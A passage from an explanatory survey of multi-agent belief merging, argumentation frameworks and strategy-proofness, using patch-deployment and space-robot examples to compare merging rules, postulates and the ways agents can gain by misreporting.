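Formula-based merging puts all the agents' statements into one set and finds the maximal consistent subsets, meaning those to which no further statement can be added without a contradiction. Each subset must include the integrity constraints. In the basic version, the group accepts whatever follows from every such subset. This resembles cautious distributed belief, except that a subset can include only some of an agent's statements, while cautious distributed belief accepts or sets aside each agent as a whole.

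Suppose Agent 1 reports two statements, p and q, and Agent 2 reports only that p is false. The maximal consistent subsets are {p, q} and {not p, q}. Both contain q, so the group accepts q and leaves p undecided.

If Agent 1 instead reports the single statement "p and q", which means the same thing, the maximal consistent subsets are {p and q} and {not p}. The second doesn't imply q, so the group no longer accepts q. Everaere and colleagues observe that rewriting a base in an equivalent form can change the result of formula-based merging but not of distance-based merging.

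This sensitivity can be useful if the form of a base shows which claims should be accepted or rejected together. If Agent 1 took both p and q from one log, and Agent 2 shows that the log is wrong about p, we have less reason to trust the log about q. But an agent may have joined two claims in one sentence only for style. A designer who uses formula-based merging therefore has to decide how agents should divide up their claims.

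Another drawback is that the combined set doesn't record who said what. If nine agents report p and one reports that p is false, the set contains just two statements, and neither has an advantage. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe rules that restore some of this information by selecting among the subsets, for example by keeping those compatible with the largest number of agents' bases. Here, the group would accept p. A distance-based rule that sums the distances also accepts p, because the total distance is 1 for accepting it and 9 for rejecting it.

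### Postulates for merging

As with opinion pools, we can compare merging rules by asking which general requirements they meet. Konieczny and Pino Pérez list nine postulates for merging under integrity constraints, numbered IC0 to IC8. In plain language:

| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| IC0 | The result satisfies the constraints. |
| IC1 | If the constraints are consistent, so is the result. |
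| IC2 | If the agents' bases and the constraints are consistent with one another, the result is all of them combined. |
| IC3 | Logically equivalent inputs give logically equivalent results. |
| IC4 | When two bases each satisfy the constraints, the merged result is compatible with both or with neither. |
| IC5 | If two groups' results have worlds in common, the joint result of the two groups includes those worlds. |
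| IC6 | In that case, the joint result includes no other worlds. |
| IC7 | If the constraints become stricter, the selected worlds that they still permit remain selected. |
| IC8 | If any selected worlds remain permitted, no others join them. |

Konieczny and Pino Pérez cite a theorem that describes every rule meeting all nine postulates. For each possible group of bases, such a rule ranks the worlds from most to least plausible and returns the highest-ranked worlds that the constraints permit. The rankings must satisfy conditions that correspond to the postulates.

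Both the sum and leximax meet all nine postulates, whatever measure of distance they use. The largest distance alone does not, because it ignores differences among the smaller distances. If one agent is at distance 5 from two worlds, the largest distance is 5 for both, even if a second agent is at distance 1 from one world and 3 from the other. None of the formula-based rules that Konieczny and Pino Pérez review meets all nine. The basic version fails IC3 because it depends on wording, and it also fails IC6 and IC8.

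Two further postulates distinguish the sum from leximax. Rules that use the sum always meet the majority postulate, which requires that a subgroup's view prevail if enough copies of the subgroup join. Rules that use leximax always meet the arbitration postulate, which favours middle positions that keep every member reasonably satisfied.

For questions of fact, majority rules seem the better choice if the agents are mostly right and their mistakes are independent. But the postulate doesn't distinguish independent sources from copies, so ten instances of one language model that share an error can outvote a few better-informed agents.

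IC2 also relies heavily on the agents being right. It requires the group to accept every statement that conflicts with nothing, however unreliable the source. If only one agent reports on the backup system and that agent is wrong, the group adopts the mistake. Merging rules resolve disagreements, so they don't protect against a false statement that nobody contradicts.

### Sources of unequal reliability

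IC4 prevents a rule from favouring one of two conflicting sources, which is reasonable only if they are equally reliable. Otherwise, a group can rank the sources and let the more reliable one prevail.

Liau describes two ways to merge conflicting statements. Both start with the most reliable source and add the others in order of reliability, as long as each is consistent with what the group has already accepted. With "level cutting", the group ignores the first source that conflicts and every source ranked below it. With "level skipping", it ignores only the conflicting source and continues down the list.

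Suppose the most reliable source reports p, the next "not p" and r, and the third q. Level cutting accepts only p, while level skipping accepts p and q. The argument for cutting is that if we reject a source, we should not rely on less reliable ones. This seems too strict when the less reliable source reports on a different matter, as q does here.

Both strategies lose r, because they discard everything that the conflicting source reported. A more trusting method that Liau discusses drops only the claims that conflict, which keeps p, q and r. It works well if each source reports a list of simple facts. Liau shows that when the statements are more complex, the result depends on how they are worded, as it does in formula-based merging.

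*Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* treats an opinion as a judgment that one world is more likely than another. A lower-ranked source's opinion counts wherever no higher-ranked source has one. If equally ranked sources disagree, the group records a conflict instead of treating the two worlds as equally likely. This matters when a new report arrives, because a group with no opinion has little reason to resist it, while a divided group should hesitate before letting it settle the disagreement.

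The paper applies this to the robot in space, which has lost contact with the system on Earth that confirms receipt of its data. The robot should keep sending data if that feedback system has failed, but stop if the data system is overloaded. In fact, the feedback system has crashed and there is no overload. A technician knows about the crash but not whether there is an overload. A manager has outdated information that the feedback system works, and an engineer has told her that an overload could never happen. The programmer who wrote the feedback software is sure it cannot fail, so she blames an overload.

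If the robot ranks all three equally, it finds a conflict over every belief. If it ranks the technician first, the manager second and the programmer third, it accepts the technician's claim that there was a crash and the manager's claim that there was no overload, and correctly keeps sending. It reaches the same conclusion if the manager and the programmer are tied below the technician, but it also records that the two disagree about whether there would have been an overload if the feedback system had been working.

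The robot may receive these opinions through several agents that have already combined their own sources. If two agents disagree, the robot cannot tell from their combined views alone which of them relied on the better source. The paper solves this by having each agent store every opinion with the rank of the highest-ranked source behind it. The robot can then compute the same result as if it had heard all the sources directly, in whatever order the reports arrive.

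The conclusion depends on the ranking, which someone has to supply. If the robot ranked the programmer first, it would conclude that there was an overload and stop sending, however many technicians ranked below her disagreed.

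## Theory of honest reports: reasoning with defaults and arguments

The merging methods above treat every statement as true or false, but agents also report default rules, such as "if the tests pass, the patch is safe". To draw conclusions from these rules, the group needs a form of inference that specifies when a rule is overridden.

### Default rules

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter gave default rules their standard form in 1980. A default has three parts, written "prerequisite : justification / conclusion". The group may draw the conclusion if it accepts the prerequisite and nothing it accepts contradicts the justification. For the patch, we can write this default for any test run:

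run passed : run covered the changed module and patch is safe / patch is safe

A's report that the first run passed gives the group the default's prerequisite. Nobody has denied that the run covered the module, so the group concludes that the patch is safe. B's report that the run skipped the module contradicts the justification and blocks the default. C then reports that a second run covered the module and passed. The default still doesn't apply to the first run, but it applies to the second, so the group again concludes that the patch is safe.

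If the default's justification were only "patch is safe", B's fact would not block the default, because skipping a module doesn't make a patch unsafe. The agent that supplies a default therefore has to state the assumption that an exception would contradict.

If rules had no justifications, new facts could not cancel a conclusion. In *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, Dastani and van der Torre apply agents' rules this way. In one of their examples, one rule always gives p and another gives "not p" whenever a holds, so the result then contains both. They deal with this later by excluding combinations of decisions whose expected consequences are contradictory.

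In Reiter's logic, an extension is a set of conclusions that the group could reasonably hold together. It contains the facts, the conclusions of all the defaults that apply, and whatever follows from these. Defaults from different agents can clash, and then there may be several extensions. Suppose another agent adds that patches by new contributors are normally unsafe:

author is new : patch is unsafe / patch is unsafe

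If the author is new and the tests passed, each default blocks the other. One extension contains the conclusion that the patch is safe, and the other that it is unsafe. A sceptical group accepts only what is in every extension, so it reaches no view on safety. It could still agree that an engineer must work tonight, if the patch must be installed in one extension and a workaround must be built in the other. A credulous group accepts anything that is in at least one extension. It therefore accepts both "safe" and "unsafe", so, as with bold distributed belief, it cannot combine its conclusions freely.

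Pooled defaults can also leave the group with no extension. Suppose three agents each contribute a rule about three reports:

- Unless we distrust report 1, we should distrust report 2.
- Unless we distrust report 2, we should distrust report 3.
- Unless we distrust report 3, we should distrust report 1.

If the group distrusts report 2, the second rule no longer gives it a reason to distrust report 3. Under the third rule, it must then distrust report 1, which removes its reason for distrusting report 2. The same problem arises if the group starts from any other report, although no rule causes a problem by itself.

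### Arguments and attacks

In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a more abstract approach that covers several earlier systems of non-monotonic reasoning. His argumentation frameworks record which arguments attack which others, but not their content. The group only has to decide which arguments to accept.

The grounded extension is the most cautious standard answer. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, give the procedure for computing it:

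1. Start with the empty set.
2. Replace the set with all the arguments it defends. In the first round, these are the arguments that nothing attacks.
3. Repeat until the set stops changing.

For the patch, let the three agents put forward these arguments:

- A: the tests passed, so the patch is safe.
- B: the tests skipped the changed module, so no test supports the patch.
- C: a later run covered the module and passed, so a test does support the patch.

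B attacks A, and C attacks B. The grounded extension changes as the arguments arrive:

| Arguments so far | Attacks | After round 1 | After round 2 | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | A | A | A |
| A, B | B attacks A | B | B | B |
| A, B, C | B attacks A, C attacks B | C | A, C | A, C |

In the first stage, the group accepts A because nothing attacks it. In the second, it accepts B and rejects A, so the patch is unproven. In the third, the group accepts only C in the first round, then restores A in the second because C attacks B, A's only attacker.

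Every framework has exactly one grounded extension, but it is empty if every argument has an attacker. For example, if the only two arguments, p and q, attack each other, the group accepts neither. A preferred extension is less cautious. It is a largest possible set of arguments that don't attack one another and that together defend every argument in the set. This example has two preferred extensions, one containing p and the other q, so the group again has to choose between sceptical and credulous conclusions.

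*Computing consensus* argues that refusing to choose is unsatisfactory in a general theory, because real arbitrators often have to exercise discretion. When deploying a patch, though, caution may be better if a delay does less harm than a fault. The question arises only when attacks form a loop, because without loops, as in the patch example, the grounded extension is also the only preferred one.

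### Combining frameworks by union or majority

Agents may disagree about which attacks hold. For example, A and C might think that the later run refutes B's objection, while B thinks it doesn't because the run used an outdated version of the patch.

Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung’s Argumentation Systems*, reject having each agent work out which arguments it accepts and then vote on them, because this discards the attacks between arguments, which may explain why an agent rejected one. Suppose only Agent 2 knows the argument that the patch is safe, and it rejects this argument because of the skipped module. Agent 1 knows about the skipped module and the later run. No agent would vote for "safe", yet the agents' combined information supports it.

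The simplest way to combine the attacks is to take their union, which includes every attack that any agent reports. Coste-Marquis and colleagues object that this gives one agent too much power. The union includes an attack that one agent reports even if 999 others have considered the same two arguments and see no attack between them. Chen and Endriss, in *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation*, call the same method the nomination rule and see some appeal in it, because the group takes seriously any conflict that a member raises.

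Majority voting includes an attack only if more than half of the agents report it. This protects the group from a single mistaken objection, but it can lose a conclusion on which all the agents agree. Chen and Endriss prove this with a pattern that we can apply to four arguments about a patch:

- Safe: the tests passed, so the patch is safe.
- Risk: the patch writes to the payment database, so it could corrupt records.
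- Trial: a trial on a copy of the database corrupted nothing.
- Filter: the database rejects corrupt records.

Agents 1 and 2 take the risk seriously but have different answers to it, and Agent 3 considers it irrelevant:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk attacks Safe | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trial attacks Risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Filter attacks Risk | No | Yes | No | No |
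| Safe is in the grounded extension | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The objection gets two votes, but each answer to it gets only one. The group therefore rejects Safe, even though all three agents accept it. As in the discursive dilemma, voting on each statement separately loses the connections between them.

A union would keep Safe in this case, because it includes both answers. But a union can also drop a claim that both agents accept. Suppose Agent 1 reports that Risk attacks Safe and that Trial attacks Risk. Agent 2 considers the risk harmless but doubts that the trial was realistic, so it reports only that Risk attacks Trial. Both agents accept Safe. In the union, however, Risk and Trial attack each other and Risk attacks Safe, so none of the three is in the grounded extension.

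Chen and Endriss show that a simple rule can avoid this problem only by always copying the framework of the same agent. Here, a simple rule is one that includes every attack that all agents report and none that nobody reports, treats all attacks alike, and decides on each attack only from who reported it. The result holds when there are at least four arguments and the rule must preserve the acceptance of any argument that all agents accept.

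Majority voting can also create a loop that no agent reported. Suppose there are three arguments, x, y and z, and three possible attacks: x on y, y on z, and z on x. Each of three agents reports a different pair of these attacks. Every agent's framework then has an unattacked argument, so its grounded extension is non-empty. But each attack gets two of the three votes, so the group's framework contains the whole loop and its grounded extension is empty.

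One remedy is to give one agent a veto over attacks, so that the group's framework contains only attacks that this agent reports. If the agent's own framework has no loop, neither does the group's. When there are at least as many arguments as agents, Chen and Endriss prove that some agent must have a veto under any rule that treats attacks alike, decides on each separately and always avoids new loops. However, the group then misses every valid objection that the agent with the veto overlooks.

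### Combining frameworks by distance

The theorems above assume that all agents report on the same arguments. Coste-Marquis and colleagues drop this assumption. In their method, the group first extends each agent's framework to cover every argument that any agent has mentioned. It then finds the frameworks closest to all the extended ones and uses them to work out which arguments to accept.

We can give one of their abstract examples a concrete meaning. There are five arguments:

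- Safe: the tests passed, so the company can deploy the patch.
- Untested: the tests skipped the changed module.
- Slow: the patch slows the server.
- Version 1: the company will deploy version 1, which doesn't slow the server.
- Version 2: the company will deploy version 2, whose tests covered the module.

Agent 1 does not know about the argument Slow. It reports that Untested attacks Safe and that Version 2 attacks both Untested and Version 1. Agent 2 does not know about Untested. It reports that Slow attacks Safe and that Version 1 attacks both Slow and Version 2. Both agents accept Safe, because each knows one objection to Safe and an answer to that objection.

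In the first step, each agent adopts the other's attacks that involve an argument new to it, as long as all agents who know both arguments agree. If they disagreed, the agent would record that it doesn't know whether the attack holds. After this step, the two frameworks differ only on how the two version arguments attack each other.

In the second step, the group measures the edit distance from each candidate framework to each agent's extended framework. An attack that is in one but not the other adds 1, and an attack on which the agent is undecided adds 0.5. Four candidates agree with both agents on everything else:

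| Attacks between the version arguments | Distance to Agent 1 | Distance to Agent 2 | Sum | Largest | Safe accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Version 2 attacks Version 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Only Version 1 attacks Version 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Each attacks the other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Neither attacks the other | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

If the group minimises the sum of the distances, all four candidates tie, but if it minimises the largest distance, only the last two remain. Either way several frameworks are left, so in the third step the group must decide whether an argument has to be acceptable in all of them, in at least half, or in just one. In *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Delobelle, Haret and colleagues (2016) found that it is less straightforward to guarantee a single resulting framework when merging several than when revising one.

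Safe is acceptable only if neither version argument attacks the other. Neither agent believes this, and it makes no sense if the company will deploy just one version. Coste-Marquis and colleagues note that a designer could constrain the result. Requiring at least one attack between the version arguments would remove the last candidate, so the group would reject Safe.

Although both agents started out accepting Safe, this seems the right answer, because no single version is both tested and fast. Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out that all agents may accept an argument for bad reasons, for example because each lacks information about some attack. Whether a rule should preserve unanimous acceptance therefore depends on what the agents know. In the database example, all three agents knew all four arguments, so the lost agreement looks like a defect of the rule. In the present example, the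 agents had different information, and the group learned something by combining it.

Distance-based merging doesn't repair the database example by itself. Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that when all agents know the same arguments, minimising the sum of the distances is equivalent to majority voting on each attack, keeping both options after a tie. Minimising the largest distance also gives the majority's framework in the database example. A designer could restrict the search to frameworks with a desired property, but Chen and Endriss point out that distance-based rules are computationally intractable.

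### Building a common framework step by step

The methods so far combine complete frameworks in one calculation. In *Computing consensus*, the agents instead start with an empty framework and build a common one argument by argument. When somebody raises an argument, they add it and decide how it relates to the arguments already there. They must include every attack that all of them endorse, may include one that only some endorse, and cannot include one that nobody endorses.

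In the patch example, suppose all the agents agree that B attacks A, but only some think C attacks B. After an agent presents C, the deliberation can continue in two ways. If the agents include the disputed attack, they accept A and C. If they leave it out, they accept B and C, and A remains rejected. The logic allows both outcomes and doesn't predict which one the agents will choose.

The paper avoids a majority rule because a single dissenter sometimes convinces everyone else. This makes the account more realistic than a vote, but it also leaves more outcomes open. The paper's formal language can express, for example, that somebody could raise an argument now after which the group will accept A whatever argument comes next. It cannot yet express that the group would still accept A after any number of further arguments. Because the supply of arguments may be endless, a group that stops deliberating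 usually has only a provisional result.

### Gradual semantics

Gradual semantics give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, whereas in the approaches above a group either accepts an argument or doesn't. Each argument starts with an initial strength, and its final strength also depends on the arguments that attack or support it. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract such a framework from the text of a debate, and explains Quadratic Energy, one formula for calculating final strength.

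For each argument, we add the strengths of its supporters and subtract those of its attackers. Call the result α, and let E = α² / (1 + α²). If t is the initial strength, the final strength is:

- (1 − E) · t, if α is zero or negative
- E + (1 − E) · t, if α is positive

Alfano and colleagues give the example of a debate on climate policy. The claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions starts with a strength of 0.7. It is attacked by the argument that the tax raises costs, which has strength 0.6, and supported by the argument that the revenue can pay for renewable energy, which has strength 0.8. So α is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and E is about 0.04, which raises the claim's strength slightly, to 0.712.

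For the patch, suppose A starts at 0.8, B at 0.9 and C at 0.7. Without any attacks, A stays at 0.8. When B attacks it, A falls to 0.44. When C attacks B, B falls to 0.60 and A recovers to 0.59. In the grounded extension, C restores A completely, but here B's objection still weakens A. This suits cases where C's answer is not certain.

A strength of 0.59 depends on the initial strengths that somebody chose, and it is not a 0.59 probability that the patch is safe. The formula also adds up the attackers, so repeating an objection increases its effect. If two agents enter B's objection as separate arguments, A falls from 0.8 to 0.19 instead of 0.44. The grounded extension would be the same with one copy or two, as long as C attacks both.

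### What the methods infer from silence

All these methods draw conclusions from the absence of objections. A default applies unless something contradicts its justification, and an argument with no attackers enters the grounded extension in the first round. If B knows that the tests skipped the module but doesn't mention it, the group accepts A as if there were no objection. If B does mention it, and C has an answer but doesn't give it, the group rejects A. One missing argument can therefore change the result in either direction, whether an agent forgot it or gains from hiding it.

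*Computing consensus* treats arguments that nobody has raised as undecided, but this doesn't solve the problem. The group still accepts A until someone raises B's objection, because an objection cannot attack A before it is raised.

Distance-based merging can make ignorance look like agreement. Suppose one agent knows argument x, another knows argument y, and nobody knows both, so nobody has considered whether x attacks y. In the version that Coste-Marquis and colleagues study, each extended framework still records that x does not attack y, because no agent has reported an attack. The merged framework then looks the same as if every agent had compared the two arguments and found no conflict.

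The general method also lets the agents record such pairs as unknown instead. The group would then keep one set of frameworks with the attack and another without it. This represents the group's knowledge more accurately, but each unknown attack doubles the number of frameworks, so ten unknown attacks would multiply it by 1,024.

The group can also require positive confirmation. In Reiter's notation, it moves "run covered the changed module" from the justification to the prerequisite. It then concludes nothing about the patch until an agent asserts that the run covered the module, so it no longer concludes "safe" from B's silence alone. But the group can do this only for exceptions it has thought of, and somebody has to check each one. If it required confirmation that no exception of any kind applied, it could hardly ever use the rule.

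## Theory of strategic reports: misreporting beliefs

An agent with preferences about which view the group adopts may misreport its beliefs. Whether misreporting helps the agent depends on the aggregation rule, its preferences and the other agents' reports.

### Measuring what an agent gains

Everaere and colleagues define manipulation by comparing two merged results, one from the agent's true base K and one from some other base K′ that it could report. A satisfaction index i assigns a number to how well a merged base suits an agent whose true base is K. If E is the collection of the other agents' bases and Δ is the merging rule, the agent can manipulate if some K′ gives

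i(K, Δ(E, K′)) > i(K, Δ(E, K))

An agent's satisfaction, with or without the lie, is measured against its true base, because lying doesn't change what the agent believes or wants. A merging rule is strategy-proof for a satisfaction index if no agent can increase its satisfaction by lying, whatever the bases and integrity constraints.

The definition needs an index because a base only separates the worlds an agent accepts from those it rejects. It doesn't show how the agent would rank merged results that contain some of each. Everaere and colleagues use three indexes:

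| Index | Value |
|---|---|
| Weak drastic | 1 if the agent accepts at least one of the merged worlds, otherwise 0 |
| Strong drastic | 1 if the agent accepts all of the merged worlds, otherwise 0 |
| Probabilistic | The share of the merged worlds that the agent accepts |

The weak index suits an agent that is satisfied as long as the group doesn't rule out its view, while the strong index suits one that wants the group to believe everything it believes. A rule that is strategy-proof for the probabilistic index is also strategy-proof for the weak index. If the rule always returns a consistent result, it is strategy-proof for the strong index as well.

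The example of the three friends planning a holiday shows how a lie can work. The three digits of each world stand, in order, for a long holiday, the seaside and the mountains. Marie would accept 000, 001 or 111. When everyone is honest, merging by summed Hamming distance selects 000, 001 and 110. Marie rejects 110, so her weak index is 1, her strong index is 0 and her probabilistic index is 2/3.

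Now suppose she leaves 111 out of her report and claims to accept only 000 and 001:

| World | Distance to Marie's true base | Distance to her reported base | Sum if she is honest | Sum if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| 111 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The other four worlds keep their sums of 3 or 4. The merged result is now 000 and 001, both of which Marie accepts, so her strong and probabilistic indexes rise to 1. Her honest report had helped 110 because that world is only one change away from 111. By hiding 111, which she likes but which wasn't going to win, she removes 110, which she dislikes, from the result.

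### Which merging rules resist

Everaere and colleagues worked out when each of the main merging rules is strategy-proof. In the table, "complete base" means that the true beliefs of the agent who might lie allow only one possible world. "No" means that the rule is not strategy-proof even with a complete base, two agents and no constraints.

| Merging rule | Weak drastic | Strong drastic | Probabilistic |
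|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic distance | Always | Always | Always |
| Hamming distance, sum | With a complete base, or with two agents and no constraints | With a complete base, or with two agents and no constraints | With a complete base |
| Hamming distance, leximax | No | With a complete base, two agents and no constraints | No |
| Maximal consistent subsets | Always | Always | No |
| Consistent subsets with the most statements | No | No | No |

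The drastic distance between two worlds is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. When these distances are summed across agents, the group selects the worlds that the most agents accept, which is close to approval voting. In the holiday example, 000, 001 and 110 each have two supporters. Marie's lie achieves nothing, because Alain and Pierre still support 110.

The same reasoning works in general. An honest agent already supports every world it accepts and no world it rejects, so a lie can only remove support from accepted worlds or add support to rejected ones. If a rejected world is among the winners, no lie can therefore help an accepted world overtake it.

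Leximax is much easier to manipulate, because it produces a compromise that an agent can shift by exaggerating. Suppose Agent 1 believes that modules 1 and 2 are faulty and modules 3 and 4 work, while Agent 2 believes that all four work. If both are honest, the group concludes that exactly one module is faulty, either 1 or 2. If Agent 1 instead reports that all four are faulty, the group concludes that exactly two are faulty, but not which two. Agent 1's true belief is now one of the possibilities, so Agent 1's weak index rises from 0 to 1.

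Everaere and colleagues explain that rules of this kind are meant to keep the result close to every base, so a small change in one base can change the result greatly. Majority rules often ignore a base that is far from the others. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) proves a related result for votes on connected statements. No strategy-proof rule can satisfy either of the paper's two fairness requirements, the maximin property and the equity property.

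When bases are merged by maximal consistent subsets, an agent can't raise either drastic index by misreporting. If an agent's base is compatible with the constraints, some maximal subset contains the whole base, so an honest agent's weak index is already 1. The agent could raise its strong index only by removing every maximal subset that conflicts with its base. It can't do this, because a consistent set of the other agents' statements remains part of some maximal subset whatever the agent reports.

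The probabilistic index gives a different result, and an agent can sometimes raise it without saying anything false. Suppose Agent 1 believes "p and q", and Agent 2 reports that p is false. If Agent 1 reports its belief as a single statement, merging leaves three possible worlds: p and q are both true, only q is true, or neither is true. One of the three fits Agent 1's belief. If Agent 1 reports p and q as separate statements, merging leaves only the two worlds where q is true, and one of the two fits. A designer could prevent this by joining each agent's statements into one, which makes the rule strategy-proof for the probabilistic index as well, but only with two agents.

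### The cost of ignoring near-misses

The drastic distance is the only method in the table that always resists misreporting, but it treats any two different reports as equally far apart. Suppose seven agents report on whether each of five modules works. Five agents each report a different module as the only faulty one, and the other two report that all five modules are faulty. With Hamming distances and sums, the group concludes that all five modules work, because four of the seven agents report that each one works. With the drastic distance, it concludes that all five are faulty, because that is the only report two agents share.

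In this example, the drastic distance gives no extra protection for the three indexes, because every agent has a complete base and sums of Hamming distances are also strategy-proof for such agents. Everaere and colleagues suggest that a designer who merges goals could require each agent to name a single world. If agents were reporting beliefs instead, this requirement would force an agent that doesn't know whether a module works to guess.

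The protection also disappears if the agents care how close the merged worlds are to their own views. All three indexes are 0 when an agent accepts none of the merged worlds, however close they are. The Dalal index accounts for closeness by dividing the smallest Hamming distance between an accepted world and a merged world by the number of basic statements, then subtracting the result from 1.

Suppose Agent 1 believes 111, but the constraints rule that world out, and Agent 2 reports 000. With the drastic distance, an honest report from Agent 1 leaves 000 as the only winner, which differs from its belief in all three bits. If Agent 1 reports 110 instead, that world ties with 000. The closest winner then differs from Agent 1's belief in only one bit, which raises its Dalal index from 0 to 2/3. Everaere and colleagues prove that none of the rules they tested on this index resists manipulation,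 even when the group merges only two complete bases. They tested the drastic and Hamming distances, each with sums and with leximax, as well as the formula-based rules.

They argue that the Dalal index suits goals better than beliefs, because a merged belief close to an agent's own still contradicts it. This seems less convincing when a base covers many separate facts. An agent that believes ten modules work would presumably rather the group be wrong about one of them than about all ten.

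### Claiming more or less than one believes

Marie's lie is an example of erosion, in which an agent claims to believe or want something more specific than it does. Its reported base is logically stronger than its true base, so the reported base allows only some of the worlds the agent accepts. The opposite is dilatation (or dilation), in which the agent claims less than it believes and so reports a weaker base.

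Every distance-based rule resists dilatation for the weak, strong and probabilistic indexes, whatever distance and aggregation function it uses. The worlds the agent accepts are already at distance 0 from its true base, so a weaker report can only reduce the distance to worlds the agent rejects.

Everaere and colleagues prove that if an agent can manipulate a rule that sums Hamming distances, for either drastic index, it can do so by erosion. The agent only needs to claim certainty about one world it accepts. If Marie reports only 000, the merged result is 000, and if she reports only 001, the result is 001. Complete bases are therefore safe for these indexes, since an agent that accepts only one world has nothing to leave out.

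The theorem gives designers a reason to watch especially for overconfidence. The other agents' ability to catch an overclaim depends on what they know about the agent making it. If they know only some of the worlds it rules out, an overclaim won't contradict what they know, because it rules out those worlds too. If they know some of the worlds the agent considers possible, they may notice that its report excludes one of those. Everaere and colleagues mention protocols that make an agent tell the others when it cannot answer a query. Under such a protocol, an agent that has admitted it doesn't know whether the tests covered a module would risk exposure if it then claimed to be certain.

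Despite the result for dilatation, an agent may gain by leaving something out. The indexes assume that each agent wants the group to share its beliefs, but an agent that is rewarded for every deployed patch may believe that the tests skipped the module and prefer that the group not believe it.

### Blocking a conclusion by denying a premise

Judgment aggregation studies votes on logically connected statements. In the earlier vote on the patch, Agent 1 accepts that the tests passed (p) and that they covered the changed module (q), Agent 2 accepts only p, and Agent 3 accepts only q. Under premise-based voting, the group votes on p and q separately and derives the conclusion "p and q" from the results. If everyone is honest, p and q each get two of the three votes, so the company deploys the patch.

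Agent 2 believes the company should not deploy. If it falsely denies p, only Agent 1 still accepts p, so the group rejects p and therefore the conclusion. Agent 3 could do the same by denying q.

Whether Agent 2 has a reason to lie depends on what it cares about. Dietrich and List distinguish outcome-oriented agents, which care only about the conclusion, from reason-oriented agents, which care only about the premises. Lying would benefit Agent 2 if it were outcome-oriented, but if it were reason-oriented it would only lose, because the group would then be wrong about p. Premise-based voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented agents. If Agent 2 cared equally about p, q and the conclusion, lying would leave it no better off, because the group would reach the conclusion it wants but get p wrong.

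Under conclusion-based voting, the group votes only on "p and q". No agent can gain by lying about it, but the group reaches no judgment on either premise.

Dietrich and List prove that if all agents are outcome-oriented and vote accordingly, premise-based voting and a direct vote on the conclusion lead to the same decision. In the example, Agents 2 and 3 each deny both premises, so the company doesn't deploy under either procedure. But under premise-based voting, the group also rejects p and q, although a majority believes each of them, so anyone who later relies on the group's view of the tests will be misled.

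### Why strategy-proof rules are rare

Dietrich and List show that a voting rule is free of opportunities for manipulation exactly when it meets two conditions, provided that agents may submit any consistent and complete set of judgments:

- Independence: the group's judgment on a statement depends only on the agents' judgments on that statement.
- Monotonicity: if one more agent supports an accepted statement, the group doesn't reject it as a result.

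Under these conditions, the group votes on each statement separately, and an honest answer can only help the agent's side. The rule is therefore strategy-proof for agents that want the group's judgments to be as close as possible to their own. Premise-based voting fails independence because the result on "p and q" depends on the votes on p and on q. A majority vote on every statement meets both conditions but can produce contradictory judgments.

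For many sets of connected statements, only a dictatorship, in which the group always copies the same agent, avoids both problems. Dietrich and List prove this for rules that always return a consistent and complete view and that can accept or reject any statement that isn't a logical truth or a contradiction. The theorem applies, for example, when the agents vote on several premises, a conclusion and the rule that connects them.

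This is the counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. When a rule chooses one winner from voters' rankings of at least three options, and every option can win, only a dictatorship is strategy-proof. Judgment aggregation differs because it takes in judgments and returns judgments. *Models of Manipulation on Aggregation of Binary Evaluations* (2012) connects the two settings with a more general model in which the group may leave some issues undecided. Belief merging can avoid the election theorem because an agent only accepts or rejects each world and the group can select several. Merging with the drastic distance is therefore strategy-proof for the three indexes without being a dictatorship.

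There are several ways around the theorem for judgments. One is for the group to accept each of p, q and "p and q" only if every agent accepts it, and otherwise reject it. If everyone takes the connecting rule for granted, this method is consistent and strategy-proof, but one mistaken agent can make the group conclude that the tests failed.

A supermajority rule lets the group leave some statements undecided. To guarantee consistent group judgments, Dietrich and List's formula requires more than n − n/z votes from n agents to accept or reject a statement. Here z is the size of the largest set of statements that is contradictory but becomes consistent if any one is dropped. For votes on p, q and "p and q", z is 3, so ten agents need at least seven votes.

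Majority voting is also safe if the agents can be ordered from left to right so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Some theorists hope that deliberation will produce such an order. No such order exists in the patch example, because each of the three agents is outvoted on a different statement.

Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, instead require that a rule resist manipulation only when the majority's judgments are consistent if everyone is honest or would be consistent after the lie. The Kemeny rule, which selects the consistent view with the fewest total disagreements, meets this weaker requirement, so a liar can succeed against it only when the majority's judgments are inconsistent both before and after the lie.

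Opinion pools have a similar limit. A group can use the median of the reported probabilities when there are two possible answers, but with three, the medians may not sum to 1. For example, if three agents each assign 0.8 to a different answer and 0.1 to each of the other two, all three medians are 0.1, so they sum to 0.3.

*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) applies a theorem by Zhou, which implies that the possible results of a strategy-proof rule form at most a one-dimensional set unless one agent dictates the result. The possible ways to assign probabilities to three answers form a two-dimensional triangle, and any pool that adopts unanimous reports can reach every point in it. So with three or more answers, agents can manipulate any linear or geometric pool that gives weight to more than one of them, under the paper's assumptions about what agents want. The paper proves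 that a form of monotonicity is necessary for strategy-proofness but leaves open what is sufficient.

### Whether a liar needs to know the other reports

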